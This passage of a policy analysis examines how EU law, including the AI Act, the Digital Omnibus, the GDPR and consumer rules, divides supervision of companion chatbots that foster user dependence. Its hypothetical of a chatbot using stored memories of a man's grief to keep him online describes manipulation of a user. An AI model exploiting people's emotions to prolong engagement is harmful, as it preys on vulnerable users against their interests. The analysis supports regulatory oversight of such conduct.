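| Digital Fairness Act | An off switch for addictive AI features, and a ban on manipulative interfaces | Proposal |
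| KIDS Act | Redesign of chatbots likely to make minors dependent | Proposal |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation through the courts for psychological injury, without proof of fault | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December |

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Lawmakers fast-tracked the part on AI to postpone some deadlines before August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. That part became law on 27 July 2026, while the part on the GDPR is still under negotiation.

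The AI part postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A companion chatbot can be high-risk if it reads emotions from a user's voice or face, or if it counts as a medical device because its maker sells it as a treatment, but not merely because people become attached to it. Chatbots of these two kinds, which may reach some of the most fragile users, now have longer to comply. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data, so it excludes systems that infer the same emotions from text.

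The amendments also banned AI for making sexual images of people without their consent and AI for making child sexual abuse material. These bans have been in force since 2 December and do not concern dependence.

The amendments widen companies' permission to use sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Children's organisations including Eurochild (2026) had asked Parliament in a joint letter to keep children's data out of both bias detection and AI training. The permission lets a company check whether its chatbot treats disabled users worse than others, but not whether a user is suicidal, so the conflict between Article 9 of the GDPR and crisis detection remains.

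Besides the clause on legitimate interest that EU governments support, the Commission's original proposal for the GDPR contained a new exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep them out. The company would have to remove such data when it found them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from revealing them. The exception would have helped the company behind the app in the Belgian case with messages that slipped past a good filter, but it would not have let the company deliberately train on information about users' illnesses. Whether the exception survives depends on the negotiations.

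### Which authority gets the AI Act

Each government chooses its own authorities for the AI Act, and their choices differ widely. Luxembourg's government proposed in 2024 to give the main role to its privacy authority. In the Netherlands, the AP and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure recommended that they jointly coordinate the work. Italy chose its cybersecurity and digital agencies rather than the Garante, and Germany's government chose the regulator for telecoms and energy networks. Ireland named 15 existing bodies in 2025, including the DPC. France's 2025 plan divides responsibility for the Act's bans. The consumer authority and the media regulator would handle manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability, while the CNIL would mainly handle biometrics, emotion recognition and predictive policing.

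With a single authority, the same officials can examine what a companion chatbot remembers about a user and how it uses that memory to keep them talking. In Italy, the Garante can investigate the memory, while the cybersecurity agency can investigate the manipulation. But the Clothoff case showed that the Garante may still act on a harm that lawmakers have assigned to another regulator.

None of these bodies has obvious expertise in mental health. The AI Act requires authorities to have staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and risks to health and safety, but it does not mention psychology. The GDPR requires only that the members of an authority have experience, particularly in data protection. The French plan comes closest to matching the task with existing skills, since consumer officials are used to judging whether a seller has put too much pressure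 on a customer, but they would still need clinicians to distinguish attachment from dependence.

Hiring clinicians for every authority in 27 countries would be wasteful. The AI Act lets governments call on a panel of independent scientific experts, and the Commission could add psychologists and psychiatrists to it. Ireland would benefit most, because it supervises the largest general chatbots and has divided the work among many bodies.

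Privacy authorities have a clearer advantage in independence. The GDPR requires them to have "complete independence", including from governments. The AI Act also requires authorities to act independently and impartially, but it provides fewer guarantees. Italy's cybersecurity agency, for example, answers to the prime minister. This matters if a government wants to attract AI companies and one of its agencies has to decide whether to take a popular chatbot off the market.

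### The duty to ask first

Two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same use of data. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had banned Facebook from combining users' accounts with data from other websites and apps without their consent, relying partly on the GDPR. Meta objected that only data protection authorities could apply that law.

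The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so for its own case, on certain conditions:

- It must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, and may not contradict that ruling.
- If it is in doubt, or if a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority.
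- The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time. If it does not answer or does not object, the competition authority may continue.

The Court based this on the duty of sincere cooperation, which binds all national authorities, so the same conditions presumably apply to consumer protection and AI authorities.

Suppose France's consumer authority suspects that a general chatbot run from Dublin uses stored memories of a man's grief to keep him online. It can judge the pressure on him under consumer law alone. If its case also depends on whether the company could lawfully use the memories, it must look for a decision by the Irish DPC and, if necessary, ask the DPC. It will rarely find a decision, because the DPC does most of its work on AI through private talks. This gives other authorities more freedom to form their own view, but they may have to wait for the DPC's reply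 first.

Companies also fear double punishment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to regulators in 2022, after Belgium's postal regulator and its competition authority both fined the postal company bpost over the same discounts. The Court allowed two sets of proceedings if the law makes the overlap foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty is proportionate.

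The rule is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a missing age check and a manipulative plea are different conduct and two authorities can punish them separately. It matters when both want to punish the same conduct, such as the use of the man's memories. Under the AI Act, authorities must take into account fines under other laws for the same conduct, but if the second authority acts years after the first, a court may overturn its fine.

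### Proposals for dividing the work

In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that governments consider privacy authorities as supervisors for many kinds of high-risk AI, citing their independence and their experience with technology that affects fundamental rights. One body could then handle most of a case. But most companion chatbots are not high-risk, the authorities lack clinical knowledge, and officials trained in the GDPR may keep looking for a data problem when the conversation itself is causing the harm.

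The Commission is moving towards central enforcement. It already supervises the largest services under the DSA and wants similar powers under the Digital Fairness Act. The Digital Omnibus has also expanded the role of its AI Office. The Commission's original proposal would have put that office in charge of chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest platforms. Central enforcement avoids the kind of dispute over competence that lost Italy its fine against OpenAI. However, the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade agreements, and it is unlikely to spend much time on a companion app with 50,000 users.

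EDRi prefers several regulators that work closely together. Its position paper *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) calls for a general duty of fairness and strong enforcement across regulators. It also proposes that addictive design be presumed unfair if it relies on emotional profiling. This presumption may matter more than the choice of regulator, because the company would have to show that its design is harmless, and no authority would have to prove harm. Businesses would object that almost any companion chatbot responds to emotion, so the presumption could cover the whole product. Limiting it to features that a company has tested for their effect on how long people use the product would meet much of that objection.

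BEUC focuses on redress. It wants easier compensation for psychological damage, stronger collective lawsuits, and regular audits and reports. Lawsuits can help people whom an authority has overlooked, and lawsuits in America appear to have influenced Character.AI more than the Italian inquiry did. But they usually come after the damage, and isolated users may be the least likely to join them.

Consumer authorities are best placed to lead when an adult cannot leave a companion chatbot, because they do not have to find a fault in how the company handles data before judging whether it pressured the user. They would need the new powers in the Digital Fairness Act and access to clinicians. Privacy authorities could then concentrate on the data the company keeps, infers and uses for training, and pass on any engagement tests and impact assessments they find. Privacy authorities should still act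 first when the user is a child, because they can already order an age check while the other authorities wait for their laws.
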